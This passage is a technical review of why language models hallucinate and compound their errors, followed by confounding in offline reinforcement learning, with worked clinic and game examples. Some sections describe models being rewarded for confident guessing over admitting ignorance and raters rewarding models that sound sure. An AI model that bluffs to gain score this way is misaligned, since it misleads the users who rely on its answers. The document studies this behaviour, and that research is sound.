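Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after *pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement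 in the data is true.

Developers then refine the model in *post-training*, which could teach it to admit ignorance. But most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the example above, a random guess at the author earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If the test deducted 0.2 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.08 points on average, and a model trained for high scores would do better to abstain.

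This account does not depend on a hidden confounder or on how the model generates text. It is compatible with self-delusion, which would explain why the model elaborates on a guess it made for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues list "snowballing effects" among the causes that earlier researchers proposed, but their theory does not determine how much each cause contributes.

The word "delusion" can be confusing because *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) borrows it from psychiatry, where it means a false belief held with extraordinary certainty. A model could have such a belief without having mistaken its own output for evidence.

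### What models do after a mistake

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave early evidence that one error leads to others. They built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could therefore reject most of the claims, but still made them when justifying an earlier answer. Self-delusion could explain this, but so could the models having learned to write consistent explanations.

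In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied a task that required almost no inference. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of a long conversation, the team replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong.

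Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The team scored each turn by whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the decline did not come simply from carrying old errors forward. The effect was no weaker in larger models, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were unaffected.

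The model was given every fact it needed, so a hidden fact cannot explain this result. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text makes more errors when it continues a history that contains errors. In confounding terms, the history would be evidence about the competence of whoever produced it. The experiment does not directly test this explanation.

Another experiment suggests that a mistaken belief about the answer is not the only cause. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts at a problem in the context of 11 models, and performance fell by 10–20% across eight reasoning tasks. The new solutions often repeated the structure of the earlier errors. The effect persisted with external feedback, and even when the models successfully checked the earlier work. A model that has recognised an attempt as wrong should no longer treat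 it as evidence of the right answer, so at least part of the effect probably comes from copying the form of the reasoning.

Models can also ignore or repair an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly, changed one step of their written reasoning and made them continue from there. Under the paper's corrected grading, the models bypassed the false step without comment in 45.3% of cases, corrected it in 26.9% and reached a wrong answer in 27.8%. Under simpler grading rules, the last figure was 43.0%. Because the models could already solve these questions, the results are weak evidence about guesses at facts they do not know.

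Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how the chance of an unsupported factual claim in a long answer depended on whether it followed a supported or an unsupported one. After a supported claim, the chance fell from 0.74 in the smallest of four models to 0.29 in the largest. After an unsupported claim, it was 1.08 times as high in the smallest model and 1.71 times as high in the largest, which implies chances of about 0.80 and 0.50. The largest model was therefore more reliable in both situations, although an earlier unsupported claim made a bigger difference to it.

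These comparisons are also confounded. Two neighbouring claims may both be wrong because they concern the same obscure part of a subject, even if the first error did not cause the second. Chakrabarti restricted one analysis to answers that contained both kinds of claim, which controls for the difficulty of the topic as a whole but not for differences in difficulty between its parts.

He also changed the models' next-word probabilities at risky points to reduce the spread of their disagreement with a stronger "oracle" model, while holding the average disagreement fixed. This lowered the later rate of unsupported claims by 35–74% in six models. When he intervened only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, he prevented 21–60% of the second errors. This is better evidence that something between the two claims matters, but because the intervention used the oracle's probabilities at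 every affected word, some of the improvement may have come from the oracle's knowledge rather than from breaking the link between errors.

### Forced answers and borrowed reasoning

If an experimenter picks a model's first answer at random, that answer carries no information about the world. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters this way. He wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He put a randomly chosen "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn as its answer to one question, then asked another about the same subject. He measured how much the forced answer changed the log odds of the model answering "Yes" to the second question.

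The forced answer shifted later answers, and most of the shift depended on a single pattern of internal activity in each model. Removing this pattern left at most 17% of the shift, whereas removing a random pattern left at least 75% of it in the instruction-tuned models, which were post-trained to follow requests.

However, the main version of the experiment does not cleanly test for self-delusion, because the model was instructed to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. A real respondent's first answer is evidence about that person's other opinions, so it can reasonably influence the second answer of a model playing the respondent. Armstrong also tested an ordinary assistant, for which this justification is weaker, but the questions were still mostly matters of judgement.

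His comparison of training stages is more relevant. In three base models, which had only been pretrained, a fixed push along the shared pattern moved the second answer in the opposite direction for 0–21% of questions. This rose to 14–49% in their instruction-tuned versions and was 96% in a later release built on one of the same base models. So post-training changed how the models used their earlier answers but did not make them disregard those answers.

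Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a model's written reasoning could override its observations. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It received the complete grid at every step, so nothing relevant was hidden. The team combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another and forced an immediate choice. The agent gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, depending on where the team cut the reasoning off. It gave only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the grid it was shown.

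A single sentence could have a similar effect. The team interrupted the agent's reasoning to insert a statement that its second-choice move was correct. The agent always switched to that move if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also concludes that earlier errors can mislead initially confident models.

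Self-delusion should be weak when the observations reveal everything, so the grid experiment suggests a broader tendency to follow the reasoning, whatever its content. The agent also had to choose immediately, so it could not check the borrowed text against the grid. Okcu and colleagues found that wrong moves do not always come from wrong beliefs. In three examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and moved into the wall anyway.

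### Recognising their own text

To treat its own words as actions, a model must first be able to distinguish them from other people's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models respond differently to text they have generated. They measured the *entropy* of each next-word prediction,

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next word or word fragment v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and higher when it spreads its probability over more possibilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and an even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

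The main experiment used five post-trained models from different developers. Each answered the same 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work, and then read all five sets of answers as if it were producing them itself. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This pattern cannot be explained by one model writing text that was more predictable for all five.

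Models with about 2 billion parameters were roughly as certain about other models' text as about their own. The difference in certainty grew with model size and reached 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. Telling the models to write as a pirate or a scientist did not remove it.

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap, but it was tested on answers that the post-trained version had written. In a second experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey avoided this problem by testing each model on text it had generated itself. They used copies of OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters, that its developers had released from successive stages of training.

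| Stage of OLMo-3 | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After training on preferences between answers | Lower everywhere |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

Part of the mechanism seems to be simple. A model's own text contains few surprises for it, because it chose each word from its own predictions. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single words of varying probability to a text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If S is the surprise of the added word (minus the logarithm of its probability) and H is the entropy before it, the change was roughly

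ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

Surprising words raised the entropy and expected ones lowered it. The sensitivity a was similar in the base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero except in chat format, where it was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a word that was exactly as surprising as expected. Artificially strengthening the model's internal signal of surprise raised entropy, which suggests that the signal helps cause these changes. A model could therefore respond differently to its own text without any record of having written it.

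Lower entropy does not show that a model has stopped deluding itself. In the prize-or-frog problem, a deluded model assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, so its entropy is zero, while a model with correct beliefs has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If a model took its guess about Maxwell as fact, its entropy would also fall. The experiments measured the models' certainty but not their accuracy, and the questions covered general topics on which the models had little need to guess.

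Some of the added certainty is probably justified. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, post-trained models concentrated on far fewer foods than base models did, and they appeared to settle on a topic before writing their first word. If such a model writes "haggis", the answer will be about haggis, because the model's plan determines the topic. Its words are good evidence of that plan, but not of outside facts such as who wrote a research paper.

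The findings also affect how to interpret experiments that insert errors into a model's output. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that researchers might have written the start of its answer. In five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. If models can distinguish inserted text from their own, they may respond differently to an inserted mistake than to one they made themselves.

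### Demonstrations, preferences and real outcomes

In OLMo-3, recognition of its own output appeared after training on fixed examples and spread to other formats after training on fixed preferences. Both stages came before the final one, which was the only stage to use answers that the model generated during training. A model can therefore begin to treat its own output differently without interaction. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns makes a model more confident in that role, so its own text becomes more predictable to it, which increases its confidence further. They say this explanation is incomplete.

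This result complicates the argument for online fine-tuning but does not refute it. The argument is about what the training data show about the results of the agent's actions, and a model can learn to recognise its own style without learning how often its guesses are right. The OLMo-3 experiment also followed a single sequence of stages, each adding more training, so it cannot show what reinforcement learning would have done without the earlier stages.

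Data from another source need not be confounded, either. If another model with the same information guessed who wrote 1,000 papers and someone marked the guesses, a model could learn from the records how often such guesses are right, without making any itself. Examples written by experts are riskier, because the experts may use facts that the model lacks. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding by Gekhman and others (2024) that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. This might happen because models learn to make confident statements without the knowledge behind them, though other explanations are possible.

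Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether fixed examples could teach models to correct themselves. They inserted artificial errors into written reasoning and trained models to notice and repair the errors, but not to produce them. The method did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks. When a model caught one of its own mistakes, it often repeated the mistake in its correction.

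Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the artificial errors and the models' real errors. These differences persisted even when the artificial errors covered the real ones well. They argue that this helps explain why reinforcement learning succeeds, since the model trains on its own errors. But the problem they describe is distribution shift, so the result is not evidence of self-delusion.

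The source of the feedback matters as well. Douglas and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings guide the training, among the methods that retrain a model on its own output. If a model's guesses about who wrote a paper are right only 10% of the time, a rater who doesn't know the author can't teach it that, and may reward it for sounding sure. If the model can instead check each guess against the title page, the feedback will confirm only one guess in ten.

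Even a model that has learned this may keep guessing if it gets no credit for admitting ignorance. A test for self-delusion should therefore examine what the model predicts after it guesses. Researchers could choose papers whose authors the model does not know and supply an author's name, presented as the model's own guess, a user's claim or a search result. They could then compare the model's predictions about the title page with the truth, before and after it trains on the outcomes of its own guesses.

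## Where the guarantees stop

The proof that training on an agent's own interactions removes confounding bias assumes a simple problem. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their formal treatment covers only hidden variables that act at a single step, in decision processes with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. Their appendix extends the formula to longer histories, but only for a model that uses everything it has seen so far.

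Restricting the theory to finite sets of actions is a minor limitation in itself. Suppose there are infinitely many actions and action n succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n. No action is best, so there is no optimal policy to converge to, but retraining on successes keeps moving probability towards higher-numbered actions, and the success rate still approaches 1.

Endless tasks are a bigger problem because a proof that works backwards from the last decision has no starting point. A patient with a chronic disease, for example, has no final visit, so there is no final success to condition on. The earlier convergence proof by Štrupl and colleagues allows general positive rewards, so it does not need a single success at the end.

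### Hidden variables that persist

Suppose someone plays the prize-or-frog game for ten rounds. If a host refills the boxes at random before every round, no strategy wins more than five rounds on average. If the prize stays in the same box, a player with a memory knows where it is after the first guess and wins 9.5 rounds on average. A player without a memory still wins five on average.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that if the confounder is memoryless, an agent that acts on the visible state faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities average over the hidden variable with weights P(u | s), which do not depend on who is acting. Standard methods can therefore find the best policy online, although the old records remain biased. If the hidden variable persists over time, P(u | s) generally depends on what happened earlier, and the agent faces a partially observed problem.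 The visible state may then not contain enough information to choose the best action.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that records can contradict the memoryless assumption. Under this assumption, earlier states and actions do not help predict the next state once the present state and action are known. In the game with a fixed prize, a frog in box 1 predicts another frog there in the next round, so the assumption is false. Records that pass this test may still be confounded.

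The box game is easy for a player with a memory because one result reveals everything. A lock that opens after the right sequence of 20 two-way choices can be much harder. If a light shows after each choice whether the sequence is right so far, a learner needs at most 21 attempts. Without the light, it has to search 1,048,576 sequences and will try about half of them on average. The hidden variable is whether the learner has already made a mistake, which it can't undo during that attempt.

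A lasting hidden variable can also mislead a learner whose data are not confounded. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses A or B at each of H steps and earns 1 whenever it chooses A in the good state. The agent stays in the good state as long as it has always chosen A. Once it has chosen B, each later step has a 1/H chance of being in the good state, whatever the agent does. The agent can see the state, but the state does not show whether the agent has ever chosen B.

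The records come from someone who chose between A and B by flipping a coin, and the task is to estimate the value of always choosing A, which is H. *Fitted Q-evaluation*, a standard method that applies the Bellman update to a fixed policy, gives an estimate that grows only with the logarithm of H and is about 8 when H is 100. By the tenth step, more than four-fifths of the recorded visits to the good state come from episodes that already include a B, and the estimate includes those visits in its average.

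Random exploration would produce the same kind of records, so more of it would not correct this estimate. Following the policy for one whole episode would expose the error. Recording in the state whether the agent has ever chosen B would also expose it, and would turn the problem back into an ordinary decision process. In a real task, the developer may not know which fact to add.

### Different problems with identical records

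Bareinboim and colleagues showed that two different environments can produce the same records. Kausik and colleagues construct such a pair to show how large the resulting error can be, even when the hidden variable is memoryless. Two clinics can illustrate their construction. Each month, the doctors can tell whether a patient will respond to treatment A, but they don't record it. Under treatment A, only the patients who respond have a good month, and all of them do. Under treatment B, every patient has a 50% chance of a good month.

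| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would respond to A | 60% | 40% |
| Share of responders who get A | 40% | 60% |
| Share of non-responders who get A | 60% | 40% |
| Patients who get A, according to the records | 48% | 48% |
| Good months among them, according to the records | 50% | 50% |
| Good months if everyone got A | 60% | 40% |

Over a year, giving everyone A would produce 7.2 good months per patient at the first clinic and 4.8 at the second. Any method that uses only the records must give the same estimate for both clinics, so it will be wrong by at least 1.2 months at one of them. This happens even though the confounding is fairly weak (the odds limit Λ is about 1.6). A short trial would distinguish the clinics. If 100 randomly chosen patients got A for one month, we would expect 60 good months at one clinic and 40 at the other, a difference of about four standard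 errors.

Kausik and colleagues summarise how hard this estimation problem is under different assumptions. Each entry below is about estimating the value of a new policy over H steps from unlimited records, with no interaction. The reward does not depend directly on the hidden variable. It lies between 0 and 1, so no reasonable estimate can be wrong by more than H.

| Hidden variable | Hidden influence limited to Λ = 1 + ε | No limit on hidden influence |
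|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | No method can guarantee an error below the order of εH; three methods guarantee one of order εH² | The error can be of order H |
| Persistent | The same three methods can have errors of order H | The error can be of order H in general, but exact answers are possible if the variable stays fixed for the whole episode |

There is a gap between the two results in the first cell, and the εH² bound is weak for long tasks. Once an episode has more than roughly 1/ε steps, εH² exceeds H, so the bound guarantees nothing.

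A hidden variable can be easier to handle if it stays fixed throughout an episode, because a long episode may reveal its value. Kausik and colleagues sort the episodes into groups that behave alike, estimate the new policy's value in each group and average the results, weighted by group size. Their guarantee requires long episodes, groups that respond differently in at least one common situation, and records that cover what the new policy will do.

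The method was tested in a sepsis simulator with 60-step episodes, where each patient's diabetes status was hidden. Glucose readings were also hidden from the sorting step because they would have made diabetes easy to detect. The method still estimated values much more accurately than one that ignored the hidden variable.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Kausik and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard when the agent cannot tell which group it is in, even if it knows exactly how each group behaves. No known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their own method improves a policy in small steps and is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes no longer help.

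### When the population changes

Interaction shows how well an action works on average in the population where the agent acts. Suppose a second drug raises the recovery rate of severe patients from 0.2 to 0.4 but lowers that of mild patients from 0.8 to 0.7. In the original clinic, where half the patients are severely ill, a randomised trial would find recovery rates of 0.55 with this drug and 0.50 without it. At a hospital where only 20% are severely ill, the rates would be 0.64 with the drug and 0.68 without it. Because the charts omit severity, they look the same in both places, and a program that learned from the trial would prescribe the drug at the hospital too, doing harm on average.

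The old records may also come from a different population. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study experts who could see a *context* that the environment draws once per episode. The records omit the context, but the new agent can see it when it acts. The difficulty is that nobody knows how often each context occurred in the records.

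Suppose a red or blue light tells the experts which box holds the prize, and they open box 1 in 70% of the recorded games. Red could mean box 1 if the light was red in 70% of those games, or box 2 if it was red in 30%. The records omit the light's colour, so they are the same either way, and an imitator that chooses the wrong explanation will never win. If the mix of colours were known to be unchanged, and the light was red in 70% of the imitator's own games, the imitator could infer that red means box 1. It could not infer this if red and blue were equally common.

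Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this impossibility for imitators that receive no rewards. It applies when the context does not affect the transitions and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Two expert policies could then have produced the same records, and each can be the best policy under one reward function and the worst under another. In the example with the lights, a single rewarded game would settle the question.

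They also give a positive theorem for rewards that do not depend directly on the context. Under this theorem, an imitator is optimal if it takes each action in each state as often as the expert did and every context it meets also occurs in the records. The idea is that the same frequencies earn the same average reward. But the theorem as stated also requires the best achievable reward to be the same in both populations.

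For example, a courier can take a bridge or a tunnel to work. On Mondays and Tuesdays, only the bridge gets the courier there on time. On Wednesdays neither route does, and the expert takes the tunnel. Half the records are from Wednesdays and a quarter are from each of the other days, so the expert takes the bridge half the time and arrives on time half the time. The imitator works only on Mondays and Tuesdays, equally often. If it takes the bridge on Mondays and the tunnel on Tuesdays, it matches the expert's frequencies exactly but is late every Tuesday. It would always be on time if it took the bridge every day.

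Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the agent does receive rewards, it can still use the records and converge to an optimal policy, even when the mix of contexts has changed. Their method gives the agent extra reward for resembling the expert and keeps resampling the recorded episodes so that their mix of contexts better matches the agent's own experience. In one of their simulations, a robot caregiver that ignored the change in contexts did not learn to dress a patient well.

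Liao and colleagues address a case where the agent cannot interact with the new population. Their framework combines several confounded datasets, using instruments and proxies to correct for the hidden variables. The user supplies a diagram that marks which parts of the causal process may differ between populations. Unmarked parts can carry over.

The proxy calculation for the first drug shows how this can work. In that example, the bridge function gave 0.3375 for a high nurse's score and 0.9625 for a low one. At a hospital where 20% of patients are severely ill, 26% would have a high score. The predicted recovery rate with the drug is therefore

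0.26 × 0.3375 + 0.74 × 0.9625 = 0.80

This is the correct rate for that hospital. The calculation needs only the nurses' scores from the new hospital, and no trials there. It will fail if nurses at the two hospitals score patients differently or if the drug works differently for patients of the same severity.

For single decisions, Liao and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data, if the functions belong to a bounded linear class of fixed size. Their algorithm for sequences of decisions also assumes that the transition noise is Gaussian. Both results require the proxies to carry enough information about the hidden variables, which is hard to verify.

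### Trials that nobody can run

Confounding can prevent the trial that would correct it. In the doctors' charts, the first drug appears to reduce recoveries by 29 per 100 patients. A review board that saw only those charts would probably refuse to let a program prescribe the drug at random. Online training on only the permitted treatment would then not reveal that the drug actually increases recoveries by 15 per 100.

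In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how much data learners need, Steier (2025) notes that a clinical trial cannot keep giving patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges.

A trial restricted to certain patients can correctly measure a drug's effect on them without showing its average effect on all patients. Suppose the board allows a trial of the second drug only in patients who look mildly ill to their doctors. The trial would show the recovery rate falling from 0.8 to 0.7, and the clinic would reject a drug that helps its patients on average.

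The clinic may be able to randomise the software reminder described earlier instead of the treatment, leaving every prescription to the doctors. It could then estimate the drug's effect, provided the assumptions for an instrument hold. If it cannot randomise the reminder either, it has only the wide bounds from the records.

Some actions are permitted but irreversible. Suppose one of two doors leads to a steady income and the other to a room with no exit, and only the expert knows which is which. An agent with no information has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door. It would then know which door was right, but it could use that knowledge only if it could start again. The convergence results for retraining assume fresh episodes, so they do not apply to an agent that gets only one.

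### Convergence and finite budgets

The theorem about retraining on successes describes the result of infinitely many rounds, with exact probabilities in each. Suppose the best action always succeeds and every other action succeeds half the time, but the starting policy chooses the best action only once in 10,000 attempts. In theory, the odds of choosing the best action double every round, and it becomes the most likely choice after 14 rounds.

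With 1,000 attempts per round, the best action has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first round. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it zero probability, so it can never appear in later rounds. A neural network might still give it some probability by generalising from similar actions, but the theorem does not cover this.

Results about finite budgets exist for simpler settings. They usually take the form of a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which gives a number of episodes after which the learned policy is very likely to be within ε of the best. For problems with S visible states, A actions and H steps, Steier gives the number of episodes as roughly

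S · A · H³ / ε²

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. No method can do fundamentally better on the hardest problems of a given size.

For a clinic with 100 possible charts, two treatments and 12 monthly visits, it would take roughly 350,000 patients to learn a policy that yields at most one fewer good month a year than the best policy. A clinic that enrols 1,000 patients a year would need about 350 years. Many real problems are easier than this worst case, and good records can reduce the number of trials. But the formula assumes that the state is fully visible, so a lasting hidden variable can make learning harder.

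Other guarantees replace the number of states with the number of features in a linear formula. Steier reports a bound of roughly d³H⁴/ε² for d features. For the same clinic with ten features, that is about 21 million patients, although the number no longer depends on how many different charts are possible.

Steier warns against applying such bounds to the features of an arbitrary deep network, which may not satisfy the linear assumption. He suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether their errors on held-out data grow with the length of the task. Data from a random policy matter because held-out charts written by the same doctors would contain the same confounding and could make a wrong estimate look correct.

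### What fine-tuning cannot supply

Even with unlimited safe trials in the right population, the agent cannot observe the hidden variable. In the prize-or-frog game, fine-tuning teaches the agent to expect a prize half the time instead of every time, but the agent still wins only half its games, while the expert wins them all. Fine-tuning on the padlock likewise corrected the model's predictions but hardly improved its performance.

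Douglas and colleagues expect the limits they describe to fade as a model trains on its own outputs. This is true of the agent's false beliefs, but not of the reward it loses because it cannot see what the expert saw. For a single decision, the value of seeing the hidden variable is

E[maxₐ Q(a, u)] − maxₐ E[Q(a, u)]

where both expectations average over u. The first term allows a different action for each value of u, while the second uses the same action for all of them.

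| Problem | Best result when u is visible | Best result when u is hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug, which helps everyone | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Second drug, which harms mild patients | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Prize-or-frog | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The loss depends on whether the hidden variable changes which action is best. Severity doesn't change the best action with the first drug, so a program that has learned the true effects can match the best possible policy without seeing severity. With the second drug, a test that reveals severity would allow up to five more recoveries per 100 patients.

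Correct beliefs can still improve an agent's decisions when it has alternatives to guessing. If a player may decline the prize-or-frog game and take 0.6 of a prize instead, a deluded agent still plays because it expects to win a whole prize. It gets half a prize on average, whereas a corrected agent takes the 0.6. If both agents could look inside a box before choosing, for a fee of 0.2, the corrected agent would do so and finish with 0.8, while the deluded agent would see no reason to pay.

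### The main guarantees

The last column below gives the assumption that seems most likely to fail first in practice. This is a judgement, and the answer will vary between tasks.

| Setting | What the theory guarantees | Assumption likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the agent's own interactions (Douglas and colleagues) | The model learns the effects of imposing the actions it tries | The hidden variable has the same distribution in deployment as in training |
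| Repeated retraining on successes (Douglas and colleagues; Štrupl and colleagues) | The policy converges to an optimal one | Every round computes the new probabilities exactly |
| Counterfactual teaching (Ortega and colleagues) | The agent matches the expert's action probabilities, given what the agent has seen | An expert who knows the hidden variable is available throughout training |
| On-policy imitation with a fixed hidden context (Swamy and colleagues) | The average gap to the expert tends to zero | The agent can recover from its mistakes |
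| Acting online with a memoryless confounder (Bruns-Smith and Zhou) | The agent faces an ordinary decision process | The hidden variable does not persist |
| Records with an instrument at every step (Fu and colleagues) | The learned policy approaches the best candidate as data accumulate | The confounder is memoryless |
| Records with limited hidden influence (Kausik and colleagues) | A lower bound on a policy's value, with an error of order εH² | The analyst knows a valid limit |
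| Records with a hidden variable fixed for each episode (Kausik and colleagues) | Accurate values from a finite number of episodes | The groups differ enough for an algorithm to separate them |
| Adjusted records used to speed up online learning (Wang and colleagues) | Lower regret than learning without records | The records include every variable needed for the adjustment |
| Upper bounds from records used as caps (Li and colleagues) | The caps never fall below an action's true value | The records come from the population where the agent acts |
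| Expert records with a changed mix of contexts, plus online rewards (Tennenholtz and colleagues) | Convergence to an optimal policy | The agent can see the context that the records omit |
| Several confounded datasets used for a new population (Liao and colleagues) | A policy whose shortfall shrinks as data accumulate | The user knows which causal mechanisms differ between populations |
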